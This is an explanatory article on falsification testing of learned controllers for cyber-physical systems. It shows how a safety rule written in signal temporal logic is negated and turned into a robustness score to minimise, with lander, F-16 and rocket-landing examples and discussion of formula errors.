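# From safety requirement to robustness score: negating a rule to search for failures of a learned controller

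## What does it mean to test a learned controller against a safety rule?

Falsification is a method of testing control systems in simulation. A tester writes down a requirement that the system must always meet, then searches for conditions under which the system breaks it. Engineers call these systems cyber-physical systems. They are machines, such as cars, aircraft and robots, whose software controls a physical process. The controller, or policy, is the function that maps observations, such as sensor readings, to control actions, such as a thruster setting.

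In a learned controller, that function is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error in a simulator. The network's actions earn a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. The trained network may fly very well, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from its weights about whether it will follow a particular safety rule.

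Suppose that a lander is descending onto flat ground at a height of h metres and a speed of v metres per second, and the rule is that v must stay at or below 0.5 whenever h is below 1. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses a rule of the same form for a quadcopter, which must not fly above 3 metres when its battery is below 30 per cent. A lander with a learned controller could plausibly break its rule. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing learned policies, gives the example of a spaceship agent that hits the surface at high speed because its reward put too much weight on landing fast.

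### The closed loop and what the tester can vary

At each time step, the simulator passes an observation to the controller, the controller returns an action, and the simulator computes the next state from the equations of motion. This repeats until the lander reaches the ground or time runs out. The sequence of states and actions from one run is called a trajectory. Engineers call this setup a closed loop because every action changes the next observation, so a small early error can grow or cancel out. The network therefore cannot be judged alone, because whether 60 per cent thrust is safe depends on how high the lander is and how fast it is falling.

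The environment parameters w are a list of numbers describing everything the tester may vary, and the allowed values of w form a set W. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists what w might include: disturbances such as wind, internal changes such as a different vehicle mass, sensor errors, and actuator errors such as steering that responds too strongly. The initial state usually belongs in w too. Gymnasium's documentation for *Lunar Lander*, a standard simulated lander, lists settings for gravity, wind power and turbulence, with recommended ranges for the last two.

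Some of these quantities change during a run. To describe them with a finite list of numbers, testers usually set the value at a few moments and interpolate between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a car benchmark in which seven points define the throttle over 50 seconds and three define the brake, so ten numbers specify a whole drive. The lander's gusts over a run could be described the same way.

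Each w determines a trajectory, ξ(w). Suppose w starts the lander at 10 metres and makes the altimeter read 0.2 metres too high. The controller begins its final braking a little late, and ξ(w) has v = 0.7 at h = 0.9. This breaks the rule, though the same controller with an accurate altimeter might have landed gently.

Fixing w fixes the trajectory only if w includes all the randomness in the simulator. Ghosh and colleagues set up their problem so that it does. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) lets the tester choose the initial conditions but not all of the randomness, so the same start can end in a fall on one attempt and not on the next.

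### Why average reward does not answer the question

The usual measure of a learned controller is its average total reward over many episodes (an episode is one simulated run). For the Gymnasium lander, the total rises as the craft gets slower and closer to the pad, and drops by 0.3 points for each frame in which the main engine fires. A crash subtracts 100 points, a safe landing adds 100, and an episode counts as a solution at 200. Speed is only one term in this total, and the others can outweigh it. No term sets 0.5 metres per second at a height of one metre as a limit that the lander must not exceed. A crash means that the body of the craft touches the ground, so a hard touchdown on the legs can still receive the landing bonus.

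Writing a better reward would only partly fix this, because averaging the scores is a separate problem. A lander that scores 250 on 999 descents and 50 on the thousandth, where it comes in too fast, still averages 249.8.

Recent evidence of this gap comes from *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026), which examined policies for CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The reward covers the safety constraint completely. Yet the verifier could not prove any of the policies with near-maximal average reward safe for 200 steps, and for one policy the proof stopped after 27. The policies may be safer than these figures suggest, because the verifier encloses the reachable states in boxes that are somewhat too large. It can therefore raise false alarms, and 27 is a lower bound on the number of safe steps. The policies were also decision trees, not neural networks.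 Still, a policy's average reward did not indicate whether its proof would stop at 27 steps or run longer.

An average can hide unsafe episodes even when it is an average of a safety measure. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports on simulated navigation tasks in which each episode accumulates a cost for unsafe behaviour and training aims to keep the expected cost within a budget. One standard training method achieved a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139, or 5.6 times the budget.

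Then there are failures so rare that an ordinary evaluation never meets them. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand for 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000. Someone who ran 10,000 random episodes of that agent would have had a 91 per cent chance of seeing no fall at all. As a general rule, they point out, confidence that the failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. For 95 per cent confidence the number is closer to 3/ε, all of them clean, since

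$$(1-\varepsilon)^{n} \le 0.05 \quad\text{requires}\quad n \gtrsim 3/\varepsilon .$$

To show that a failure rate is below one in 110,000 would therefore take some 330,000 episodes, more than the training itself.

### From "for every" to "there is"

A safety rule makes a demand on each trajectory separately, so the requirement on the controller has to range over all of them. Write φ for the specification, the safety requirement as a logical formula. The requirement is then that for every allowed w, the trajectory satisfies φ:

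$$\forall w \in W:\ \xi(w) \models \varphi .$$

The sign ∀ stands for "for every", and ⊨ for "satisfies". The denial of this statement is that some allowed w gives a trajectory that violates φ:

$$\exists w \in W:\ \xi(w) \not\models \varphi .$$

The negation of "the lander always obeys the rule" is "the lander breaks the rule in at least one descent". A value of w that produces such a descent, together with the resulting trajectory, is a counterexample. Testing then becomes a search for one such value in W rather than a survey of the whole set.

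Whether a single run can refute a requirement depends on the type of requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates safety properties, which say that a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which say that a good event eventually happens. A recording of the bad event refutes a safety property, but no finite recording can refute a liveness property such as "the lander will eventually touch down", because the lander might touch down after the recording stops. The lander's speed rule is a safety property, so a few seconds of simulated flight can refute it.

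Both statements apply only to W, so the choice of W is important. If W includes winds that no lander could survive, a counterexample is easy to find but useless. If W leaves out altimeter errors, the late braking described above will never appear. Ghosh and colleagues vary the physical parameters around the values used in training because a simulator's parameters are only estimates of the true ones.

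Falsification tries to establish the "there is" statement by searching for a w that violates φ, and it stops when it finds one. Ghosh and colleagues call it the "dual, and often simpler, problem" to verification. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note that the two problems differ logically only by a negation, but that falsification can make fewer assumptions about the system, the controller and the specification because its search need not be exhaustive. A search that finds no violation therefore doesn't guarantee that none exists.

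Verification tries to prove the "for every" statement. A common approach is reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system could reach and checks that this set stays clear of the forbidden region. This requires a mathematical model of the dynamics, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable for many practical systems, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in all cases. Manganaris and colleagues report that methods that run whole sets of states through a neural controller have mostly succeeded in small simulated settings, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. In one such setting, König and colleagues retrained unsafe policies for a car that has to climb out of a valley. They proved, in 53 of 60 runs, that the retrained policy gets the car to its goal within 200 steps from every starting position the environment allows.

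Estimation of failure probability asks how often the rule fails. This calls for something that neither of the other tasks needs: a probability distribution p over W that reflects how often each condition occurs in real use. The quantity of interest is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \Pr_{w \sim p}\big[\,\xi(w) \not\models \varphi\,\big].$$

Corso and colleagues consider this number important for acceptance and certification. A counterexample alone does not provide it, because a search that steers towards failures does not measure how often they would occur without steering. The violating w could be an everyday breeze or a coincidence that happens once in a thousand years.

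Most falsification work assumes only black-box access. The tester chooses w, runs the simulator and reads off the trajectory. The network's weights and the simulator's equations are either unavailable or too complicated to reason about. Corso and colleagues observe that the weights of small neural networks can be formally analyzed, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. The same black-box test works on any controller, learned or hand-written, but the tester can learn only from runs, and a detailed simulation can be slow. The number of runs a search may use is its simulation budget.

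### Formula, negation, number

A tester with only black-box access could draw values of w at random and check each trajectory against the rule. But each check returns only "satisfied" or "violated", so a thousand "satisfied" results don't indicate which values of w to try next. A descent that reached 0.49 metres per second just above the ground gets the same result as one that never exceeded 0.1.

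Falsification avoids this problem in three steps. The tester first writes the rule as a formula φ, commonly in signal temporal logic (STL), a logic for real-valued signals with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The tester then negates the formula to get the violation predicate ¬φ, which is true exactly when a trajectory breaks the rule. Finally, the tester replaces the true-or-false verdict with a robustness score ρ, which is positive if φ holds and negative if it fails. An optimiser can then search for the w with the lowest score, and any w that scores below zero is a counterexample.

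In the car benchmark of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, the car must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. On one drive the speed peaks at 119.6 within that window, and the robustness score is about +0.4. On another it reaches 120.2, and the score is about −0.2. A yes-or-no check would not distinguish the first drive from any other that passes, but the score shows that it was a near miss and therefore a good place to search further.

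### Two meanings of "robustness"

The name "robustness score" is unfortunate, because control engineers and machine-learning researchers also call a controller "robust" when it copes well with disturbances. The score is the margin by which one trajectory satisfies or violates one formula. The ability to cope with disturbances is instead a property of the controller, which Zhang and colleagues call tolerance. They define it as the largest set of deviations from normal conditions under which every trajectory still satisfies the specification.

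A controller can score high on one run and still have no tolerance for changed conditions. A lander may keep the rule with a wide margin in still air, which earns it a high score, but fail as soon as the wind picks up. Zhang and colleagues show something similar with a simulated car that has to pass between two boundaries at limited speed. Their trained controller kept to the rule under normal settings. When they changed how strongly the car responded to steering and speed commands, the same controller drove erratically and crossed a boundary.

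The two are linked, though. Computing a controller's tolerance exactly is intractable for a black-box network in a random environment, so Zhang and colleagues start from a claimed set of tolerable deviations and search it for one that produces a trajectory with a negative score. The claimed set then serves as W. They also prefer the smallest deviation that causes a violation, because they reason that conditions close to normal are the most likely to occur and that a designer will want to fix failures there first.

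## How does "slow down near the ground" become a formula, and what is its negation?

A pilot can follow the instruction "slow down near the ground", but a program can check it only after someone decides which recorded numbers to compare and with what limits. The lander's rule, that v must stay at or below 0.5 whenever h is below 1, gives the limits, but the tester must still define h and v.

### What the sentence leaves open

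Simulators often measure a craft's height at a single point, such as the centre of its body, which is still some way above the ground when the legs touch. Chowdhury and Joshi (2026), in *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, trained a policy to land a simulated rocket whose recorded altitude at touchdown is 13 units, so they subtract 13 to get its height above the pad. If a tester wrote "altitude below 1" for that rocket without subtracting 13, the condition would never be true and every crash would satisfy the rule.

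The rule must also specify the surface from which height is measured. On a slope, the height above the landing pad differs from the height above the terrain directly below. The rule must also specify whether it uses the true height or the altimeter reading. In the bad descent described earlier, the altimeter read 0.2 metres too high, so it showed 1.1 metres at a true height of 0.9. A rule based on the reading would not yet apply at that point, and the sensor error would hide the violation it had caused. Chowdhury and Joshi check each touchdown against the simulator's true state, although their policy receives only noisy measurements.

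"Slow" could refer to the downward speed alone or to the total speed. A lander that sinks at 0.3 metres per second while drifting sideways at 2 satisfies a limit on downward speed but may still tip over. Chowdhury and Joshi set separate limits, 0.2 units per frame vertically and 0.25 horizontally. They count upward velocity as positive, so their vertical limit is "velocity at least −0.2". If a tester miscopied it as "velocity at most 0.2", every falling rocket would satisfy the formula, however fast it fell.

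The limits are judgement calls. *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (2026), a companion study by the same two authors that uses a similar rocket, allows a vertical speed of only 0.15.

Finally, the rule could apply at every moment near the ground or only at touchdown. Both rocket studies check the speed only at touchdown. A lander that descends through 0.9 metres at 0.7 metres per second and brakes to 0.4 before contact would pass such a check but break the lander's rule. For the lander, h is the true height of its feet above flat ground, v is its true downward speed, and the rule applies at every moment of the run.

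### The rule in signal temporal logic

STL builds formulas out of predicates, the elementary conditions that are true or false at each moment, such as "h is below 1". Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, who turn written instructions for drones into STL, define a predicate μ as an inequality g(x) ≥ 0 on the state x. For the speed limit, g is 0.5 − v. Leaving aside the constant "true", their grammar for larger formulas is

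$$\varphi ::= \mu \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1\land\varphi_2 \mid \varphi_1\lor\varphi_2 \mid \text{always}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi \mid \text{eventually}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi \mid \varphi_1\,\text{until}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2 .$$

Each vertical bar separates one permitted form from the next. The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or". The three temporal operators are specific to this kind of logic:

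- "Always" over [a, b] is true at time t if φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- "Eventually" over [a, b] is true at time t if φ holds at one or more moments in that window.
- "Until" is true if φ₂ holds at some moment in the window and φ₁ holds from t up to that moment.

Many papers abbreviate "always" to G or □ and "eventually" to F or ◇. The window moves with t, so a tester can put one operator inside another, as in "whenever this happens, that follows within ten seconds".

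If a run lasts T seconds, the lander's rule is

$$\varphi = \text{always}_{[0,T]}\,(h<1 \rightarrow v\le 0.5).$$

The arrow means "implies". Logicians define "A implies B" as "not A, or B", which makes an implication true whenever its condition is false. Four moments from possible descents cover all the cases:

| Height h | Speed v | h < 1? | v ≤ 0.5? | h < 1 → v ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.0 | no | no | true |
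| 5.0 | 0.3 | no | yes | true |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | yes | yes | true |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | yes | no | false |

This matches the rule's purpose, since a lander five metres up may descend at 3 metres per second. It also means that a lander that never comes below one metre satisfies φ without the speed limit ever applying, which is called vacuous satisfaction.

### Negating it line by line

To obtain the violation predicate ¬φ, the tester puts "not" in front of the whole formula and works it inwards until it reaches the predicates:

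$$
\begin{aligned}
\neg\varphi &= \neg\,\text{always}_{[0,T]}\,(h<1 \rightarrow v\le 0.5)\\
&= \text{eventually}_{[0,T]}\;\neg(h<1 \rightarrow v\le 0.5)\\
&= \text{eventually}_{[0,T]}\;\neg\big(\neg(h<1)\,\lor\, v\le 0.5\big)\\
&= \text{eventually}_{[0,T]}\;\big(\neg\neg(h<1)\,\land\,\neg(v\le 0.5)\big)\\
&= \text{eventually}_{[0,T]}\;(h<1\,\land\, v>0.5).
\end{aligned}
$$

"Not always" becomes "eventually not" because a condition does not always hold exactly when it is false at one or more moments. The next line replaces the implication with its definition. The line after that uses De Morgan's law that "not (A or B)" is the same as "not A, and not B". In the last line, the double negation cancels, and "not at most 0.5" becomes "more than 0.5".

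The negated rule holds if, at some moment, the lander is below one metre and descending faster than 0.5. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) uses the same rules to put formulas into negation normal form, in which "not" appears only in front of predicates. It leaves the arrow in place in rules that demand a timed response to a request, because one of its checks needs it. The procedure is mechanical, so software can apply it to formulas much longer than the lander's.

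"Always" becomes "eventually" for the same reason that "for every w" became "there is a w" when the requirement on the whole controller was negated. Put together, the two exchanges give the falsifier's full task:

$$\exists w\in W\;\;\exists t\in[0,T]:\quad h(t)<1 \;\land\; v(t)>0.5 .$$

One set of conditions with one bad moment is enough, whatever the lander does afterwards.

### Two ways to get the negation wrong

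It is tempting to keep the shape of the rule and reverse only the speed limit:

$$\text{always}_{[0,T]}\,(h<1 \rightarrow v>0.5).$$

On any trajectory, exactly one of a formula and its negation must be true. This formula is not the rule's negation, because the two can both be true or both be false. If the lander hovers at five metres for the whole run, both are true. If it passes 0.9 metres at 0.7 metres per second and then brakes to 0.4, both are false, because it was too fast at one moment below a metre and slow enough at another. A search that used this formula would report the harmless hover as a violation and miss the descent that broke the rule.

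Changing "always" to "eventually" but keeping the arrow is a worse mistake. In a descent from ten metres, the formula eventually(h < 1 → v > 0.5) is already true at the start, where h < 1 is false, so every run would count as a violation. Rules of this kind use "always" with "implies", and their negations use "eventually" with "and".

The other common error is to write that the lander always violates the rule:

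$$\text{always}_{[0,T]}\,(h<1 \,\land\, v>0.5).$$

For this to be true, the lander would have to be below one metre and too fast throughout the run, so no descent that starts at ten metres can satisfy it. The search would find nothing for any controller, even one that crashes every time, and the tester could easily mistake that result for evidence that the controller is safe.

All three errors show up when you evaluate both formulas on a few handmade trajectories, such as a gentle landing, a hover and a descent with one brief burst of speed.

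### Other rules about the ground

Some ground rules need no condition at all. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe the benchmarks for a yearly competition between falsification tools. One benchmark is a model of the system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. With a for the aircraft's altitude, its rule and the negation are

$$\text{always}_{[0,15]}\,(a>0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{eventually}_{[0,15]}\,(a\le 0).$$

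The tools can vary only the aircraft's initial attitude, with a roll of 36 to 51 degrees and the nose 63 to 72 degrees below the horizontal. Each test lasts 15 seconds. The rule is hard to misread, but it's weak. A pull-up that clears the ground by one metre satisfies it, and so does a dive that would crash after 16 seconds.

*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) checks stricter rules on a simplified F-16. One requires the altitude to stay between 300 and 13,000 metres at all times. This rule joins two limits with "and", so by De Morgan's law its negation uses "or", and the aircraft breaks the rule if it is ever below 300 metres or above 13,000. An F-16 that levels out at 200 metres passes the competition's rule but fails this one.

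Another of their rules concerns recovery. Whenever the aircraft is below 500 metres, it must get back to 700 metres or more within a set time and stay there for a set time, both of which they put at 10 seconds. Chalupa and colleagues write the rule in a more expressive logic, but it also fits into STL, with one operator inside another:

$$\psi=\text{always}\,\big(a<500 \rightarrow \text{eventually}_{[0,10]}\,\text{always}_{[0,10]}\;a\ge 700\big).$$

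The outer "always" covers the whole run. The same steps as before give the negation, except that "not" now has two more temporal operators to pass through, and each of them changes into the other:

$$\neg\psi=\text{eventually}\,\big(a<500 \,\land\, \text{always}_{[0,10]}\,\text{eventually}_{[0,10]}\;a<700\big).$$

In words, the negation is that the aircraft is below 500 metres at some moment and, wherever in the next ten seconds the recovery is taken to start, the altitude is below 700 metres at some point in the ten seconds after that start. This is easier to bring about than "the aircraft never regains 700 metres", which many people would write down as the violation. Suppose the aircraft is below 500 metres, climbs back to 700 after eight seconds, and dips to 690 at the fifteenth. It has regained the height but still broken the rule, because every ten-second window that starts within the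 first ten seconds contains either part of the climb or the dip.

Judging such a rule at one moment can require up to 20 seconds of flight after that moment, which is longer than the competition's whole simulation. In the semantics of Dokhanchi and colleagues, the window is cut off where the recording ends. An aircraft that drops below 500 metres shortly before the end and reaches 700 in the final instant then counts as recovered, although the recording doesn't show it holding that height. A tester who wants to catch relapses must therefore make the simulation long enough to include them.

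### What an omitted condition costs

The rocket of Chowdhury and Joshi shows what happens when a formula is clear and consistent but leaves out something that matters. A landing succeeds if the rocket touches down within 16 units of the pad's centre and respects both speed limits. Writing d for the distance from the centre, v_z for the upward velocity and v_h for the horizontal speed, success at touchdown and its negation are

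$$d\le 16\,\land\, v_z\ge -0.2\,\land\, v_h\le 0.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad d>16\,\lor\, v_z<-0.2\,\lor\, v_h>0.25 .$$

Neither formula includes the rocket's angle. In 100,000 simulated episodes with wind, turbulence and sensor noise, 96,656 landings met the three conditions. Their average tilt was 4.93 degrees, but the largest was 50.71 degrees, more than halfway from upright to lying flat. Chowdhury and Joshi warn that such a tilt raises serious concerns about whether the rocket would stay standing, and that their 96.656 per cent should not be read as the rate of upright landings.

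They give no success rate for a stricter rule with a 10-degree limit, because that would require recounting the episodes, but their figures imply that it could be no higher than about 91.8 per cent. Five per cent of the accepted landings had tilts above roughly 10.1 degrees, so at least about 4,800 of them would fail the stricter rule.

The omission was deliberate. The rocket starts more than 1,000 units away from the pad and has to tilt to accelerate sideways and to brake, so the authors switched off the continuous penalty for tilt in the last stage of training. The bonus for a successful touchdown still included a tilt term, but it was too small to discourage tilted landings. Under their formula, a landing at 50.71 degrees earns about 25 points less than an upright one, but still at least 19.

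Negating the rule does not add requirements that the rule left out. The negated formula above is true of an episode that misses the pad, comes down too fast or drifts too fast. Of the 3,237 touchdowns that failed, 3,179 missed the pad, 491 were too fast vertically and 452 were too fast horizontally, with some overlap. A search for violations could find more cases like these, but it could never find the landing at 50.71 degrees, because that landing satisfies the rule. Adding "tilt at most 10 degrees" to the rule would add "or tilt above 10 degrees" to the negation, and the search could then find it.

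The missing condition can go unnoticed if the controller happens to meet it anyway. Chowdhury and Joshi's companion study used a deterministic simulator, and its success flag also ignored tilt. When they checked the recorded angles separately, all 100,000 touchdowns were within 10 degrees, and the average tilt was 0.4 degrees. Anyone who had seen only these results could reasonably have concluded that a tilt condition was unnecessary. The two studies trained separate policies, so the weather may not be the only reason their results differ.

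Leaving a condition out of the "if" part of a rule can also make the rule too strict. If the tester forgets "h below 1" in the lander's rule, the speed limit applies at every height, and the search will falsely report an ordinary fast descent at five metres as a violation. Leaving a condition out of the "then" part, such as the tilt limit, instead makes the search miss real failures.

### Errors by people

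Dokhanchi and colleagues began to study mistakes in formulas after testing a graphical tool that lets engineers draw a requirement instead of writing it. A few of the resulting formulas were wrong. To find out whether the drawing interface caused the errors, they ran an online survey that asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to write formulas by hand from requirements in plain English. Preliminary results indicated that these people made errors too, so the interface could not be the only cause.

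One requirement in the survey was that a car's speed should exceed 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stay above 100 for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic answered

$$\text{eventually}_{[0,30]}\,\big(v>100 \rightarrow \text{always}_{[0,20]}\;v>100\big).$$

This formula is true of every possible drive, even one in which the car stays parked. If the speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the condition is false at that moment and the implication is true. Otherwise, the car is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, so the implication is true at the start. The respondent had put an arrow inside "eventually" where an "and" belonged, the same mistake as in the lander's faulty negation. Because the formula is always true, its negation is always false, and a falsifier could never find a counterexample, however many simulations it ran.

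Software can detect errors of this kind before anyone runs a simulation. The checker that Dokhanchi and colleagues built first tests whether a formula is true of every trajectory or of none, then looks for redundant parts, and finally looks for parts that have no effect on the outcome. For example, if a formula requires a speed above 100 now or a speed above 80 within the next ten seconds, the first condition has no effect, because any car that meets it also meets the second. The person who wrote the formula probably meant something else. Dokhanchi and colleagues ran the checker on formulas from a user study and concluded that errors in requirements are common and that the checker can resolve many of them.

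All these checks, however, examine only the formula itself, not whether it matches what its author wanted. Chowdhury and Joshi's three landing conditions would pass them, because the conditions are satisfiable and none makes another redundant.

### Translation by language models

Since writing formulas by hand is slow and error-prone, several groups have trained language models to do it. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains LLaMA 3-8B, a fairly small open model, on pairs of English sentences and STL formulas, then improves it by reinforcement learning with four rewards. One reward measures how closely the model's formula, translated back into English, matches the original sentence.

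They tested the system on 2,000 examples from each of two collections. STL-DivEn consists of examples that GPT-4 helped to generate and people verified, while a program produced the DeepSTL collection from templates. The score is formula accuracy, which measures exact token-level agreement with a reference formula:

| Translator | STL-DivEn | DeepSTL collection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.33% | 22.62% |
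| DeepSeek | 47.90% | 25.37% |
| LLaMA 3-8B, trained on pairs only | 49.56% | 28.50% |
| KGST (trained model, refined by GPT-4) | 55.87% | 45.38% |
| RESTL | 68.38% | 59.85% |

The scores probably understate how often the formulas have the right meaning, because a formula that expresses the same requirement in a different form scores lower. Fang and colleagues therefore also asked five trained annotators to compare outputs for 100 sentences sampled from the test sets, without knowing which system had produced them. On STL-DivEn, the annotators preferred RESTL to KGST in 58.7 per cent of comparisons and KGST in 15.9 per cent, and the rest were ties. The preferred formula may still be wrong. The general-purpose models in the table were also old by 2026 (the GPT-4 version dates from early 2024), so their scores don't show what current models can do.

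For falsification, the types of error matter more than the overall score. In 100 formulas from RESTL, Fang and colleagues counted 15 operator errors, 18 numerical value errors, 6 predicate errors and 14 cases of redundancy. The model trained on pairs alone made 39 operator errors and 19 predicate errors.

In one of their examples, a signal must remain below 0.3 for an interval. The simpler model used the wrong operator, "eventually" instead of "always", so its formula required the signal to be below 0.3 only once. That formula is violated only if the signal stays at or above 0.3 for the entire interval, so a search based on its negation would miss every brief rise to 0.3 or above. In another example, a car must brake if its rear radar detects an obstacle and it is in reverse gear. The model omitted the reverse-gear condition. A falsifier using that formula would report a violation whenever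 the car drove forwards, away from an obstacle detected behind it, without braking.

Ping and colleagues' drone system can catch a translation that is too strict, because it has to plan a flight that satisfies the formula. If no such flight exists, the system identifies the conflicting parts of the formula, and a language model decides whether to relax a deadline or a threshold, but it may never relax a safety constraint. A translation that is too lax causes no conflict, since the planner can always satisfy it. Falsification has the same limitation. An engineer can inspect and reject the counterexamples produced by an overly strict rule, as with the car driving forwards, but there are no counterexamples to show that a rule is too lax.

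## How does the negated formula become a number to minimise?

The robustness score measures how far a trajectory is from switching between satisfying and violating the formula. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, defined it for metric temporal logic, which is older than STL and also puts time intervals on operators such as "always". They showed why it was needed with two signals that both satisfy a rule, one so narrowly that a little added noise makes it fail. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, adapted the score to STL, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues (2026) still use it as the standard definition.

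### Margins, minima and maxima

The calculation first gives each predicate a signed margin. Fainekos and Pappas define the margin of a true predicate as the distance from the current state to the nearest state where it would be false, and the margin of a false predicate as minus the distance to the nearest state where it would be true. Donzé and Maler instead write the predicate as f(x) ≥ 0 and use the value of f as the margin. For the lander, both methods give "h is below 1" the margin 1 − h and "v is at most 0.5" the margin 0.5 − v.

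The value of f and the distance to the nearest point that satisfies the condition can differ when a predicate combines several quantities. One of Donzé and Maler's examples is x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 ≥ 0, where f is the left-hand side. At (0, 0), f is −2, but the nearest satisfying point is about 0.89 away.

The other rules build the score of a formula from the scores of its parts. Write ρ(φ, t) for the score of φ at time t:

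$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(\neg\varphi,t) &= -\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi_1\land\varphi_2,t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
\rho(\varphi_1\lor\varphi_2,t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
\rho(\text{always}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\text{eventually}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')
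\end{aligned}
$$

Donzé and Maler explain these rules as ordinary logic with "true" written as +1 and "false" as −1. "A and B" is then the smaller of the two values, "A or B" is the larger, and "not" flips the sign. "Always" is a long "and" over every moment in the window, so it takes the minimum, and "eventually" is a long "or", so it takes the maximum. The robustness score differs only in starting from margins instead of +1 and −1.

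To score "φ₁ until φ₂", the calculation takes, for each moment t′ in the window, the smaller of φ₂'s score at t′ and φ₁'s lowest score before t′. The formula's score is the largest of these results.

### The lander's score

The lander's rule is always(h < 1 → v ≤ 0.5), and the implication means "not (h < 1), or v ≤ 0.5". The margin of h < 1 is 1 − h, so "not" turns it into h − 1. The "or" takes the larger of h − 1 and 0.5 − v, and "always" takes the minimum over the run:

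$$\rho(\varphi,\xi)=\min_{t\in[0,T]}\ \max\big(h(t)-1,\ 0.5-v(t)\big).$$

When no time appears, as here, the score is for the start of the run. Ghosh and colleagues similarly turn their quadcopter's rule into max(b − 0.3, 3 − h), where b is the battery level and h is the altitude.

Here are two descents, A and B, each recorded at four moments:

| Descent | h | v | h − 1 | 0.5 − v | Larger of the two |
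|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 | 2 |
| A | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | **0.1** |
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 | **−0.2** |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Descent A scores 0.1 and obeys the rule, while Descent B scores −0.2 and breaks it. The third moment determines both scores, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call such a moment the critical time. At that moment, B is 0.4 metres per second over the limit but only 0.2 metres below the height at which the limit starts to apply. Its score is −0.2 rather than −0.4 because undoing the violation takes a numerically smaller change in height than in speed.

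### What the sign and the size guarantee

Fainekos and Pappas prove that a trajectory with a positive score satisfies the formula and one with a negative score violates it. A falsifier that finds a negative score therefore does not need to check the formula further.

A score of zero does not, in general, determine whether a formula is true. The distance to a limit is zero for a state exactly on it, whether or not the predicate includes the limit, so "v at most 0.5" and "v below 0.5" have the same margin. Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfied by convention, while Ghosh and colleagues take what they call a pessimistic outlook and count it as a violation. Neither convention can be applied to both a formula and its negation, because if φ scores zero, so does ¬φ, and the two would be both true or both false. The lander's rule holds at h = 1 and at v = 0.5, so a zero score means that the lander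 obeyed it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues accept only scores below zero as counterexamples.

If a trajectory has a nonzero score r, every trajectory that stays less than |r| away from it at every moment has the same verdict. Any descent whose height and speed both differ from A's by less than 0.1 at all four moments therefore also obeys the rule. Any descent that stays less than 0.2 away from B's also breaks it, so numerical errors in the simulator smaller than 0.2 could not have caused the violation.

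In Donzé and Maler's version, the guarantee applies to changes in the value of f, not changes in the state. Suppose f = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 has the value 0.3. If x₂ falls by only 0.2, f falls by 0.4 to −0.1, and the condition fails.

The score may understate how much disturbance a trajectory tolerates. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two intervals cover −2 to 2, so the signal can move by almost 2 without breaking the rule. But the score is only 1, because it is the larger of the margins for the two intervals, and both margins are 1. In an extreme case, the rule is that the signal must be at least 0 or at most 0. No signal can break this rule, but a signal at 0 still gets a score of 0.

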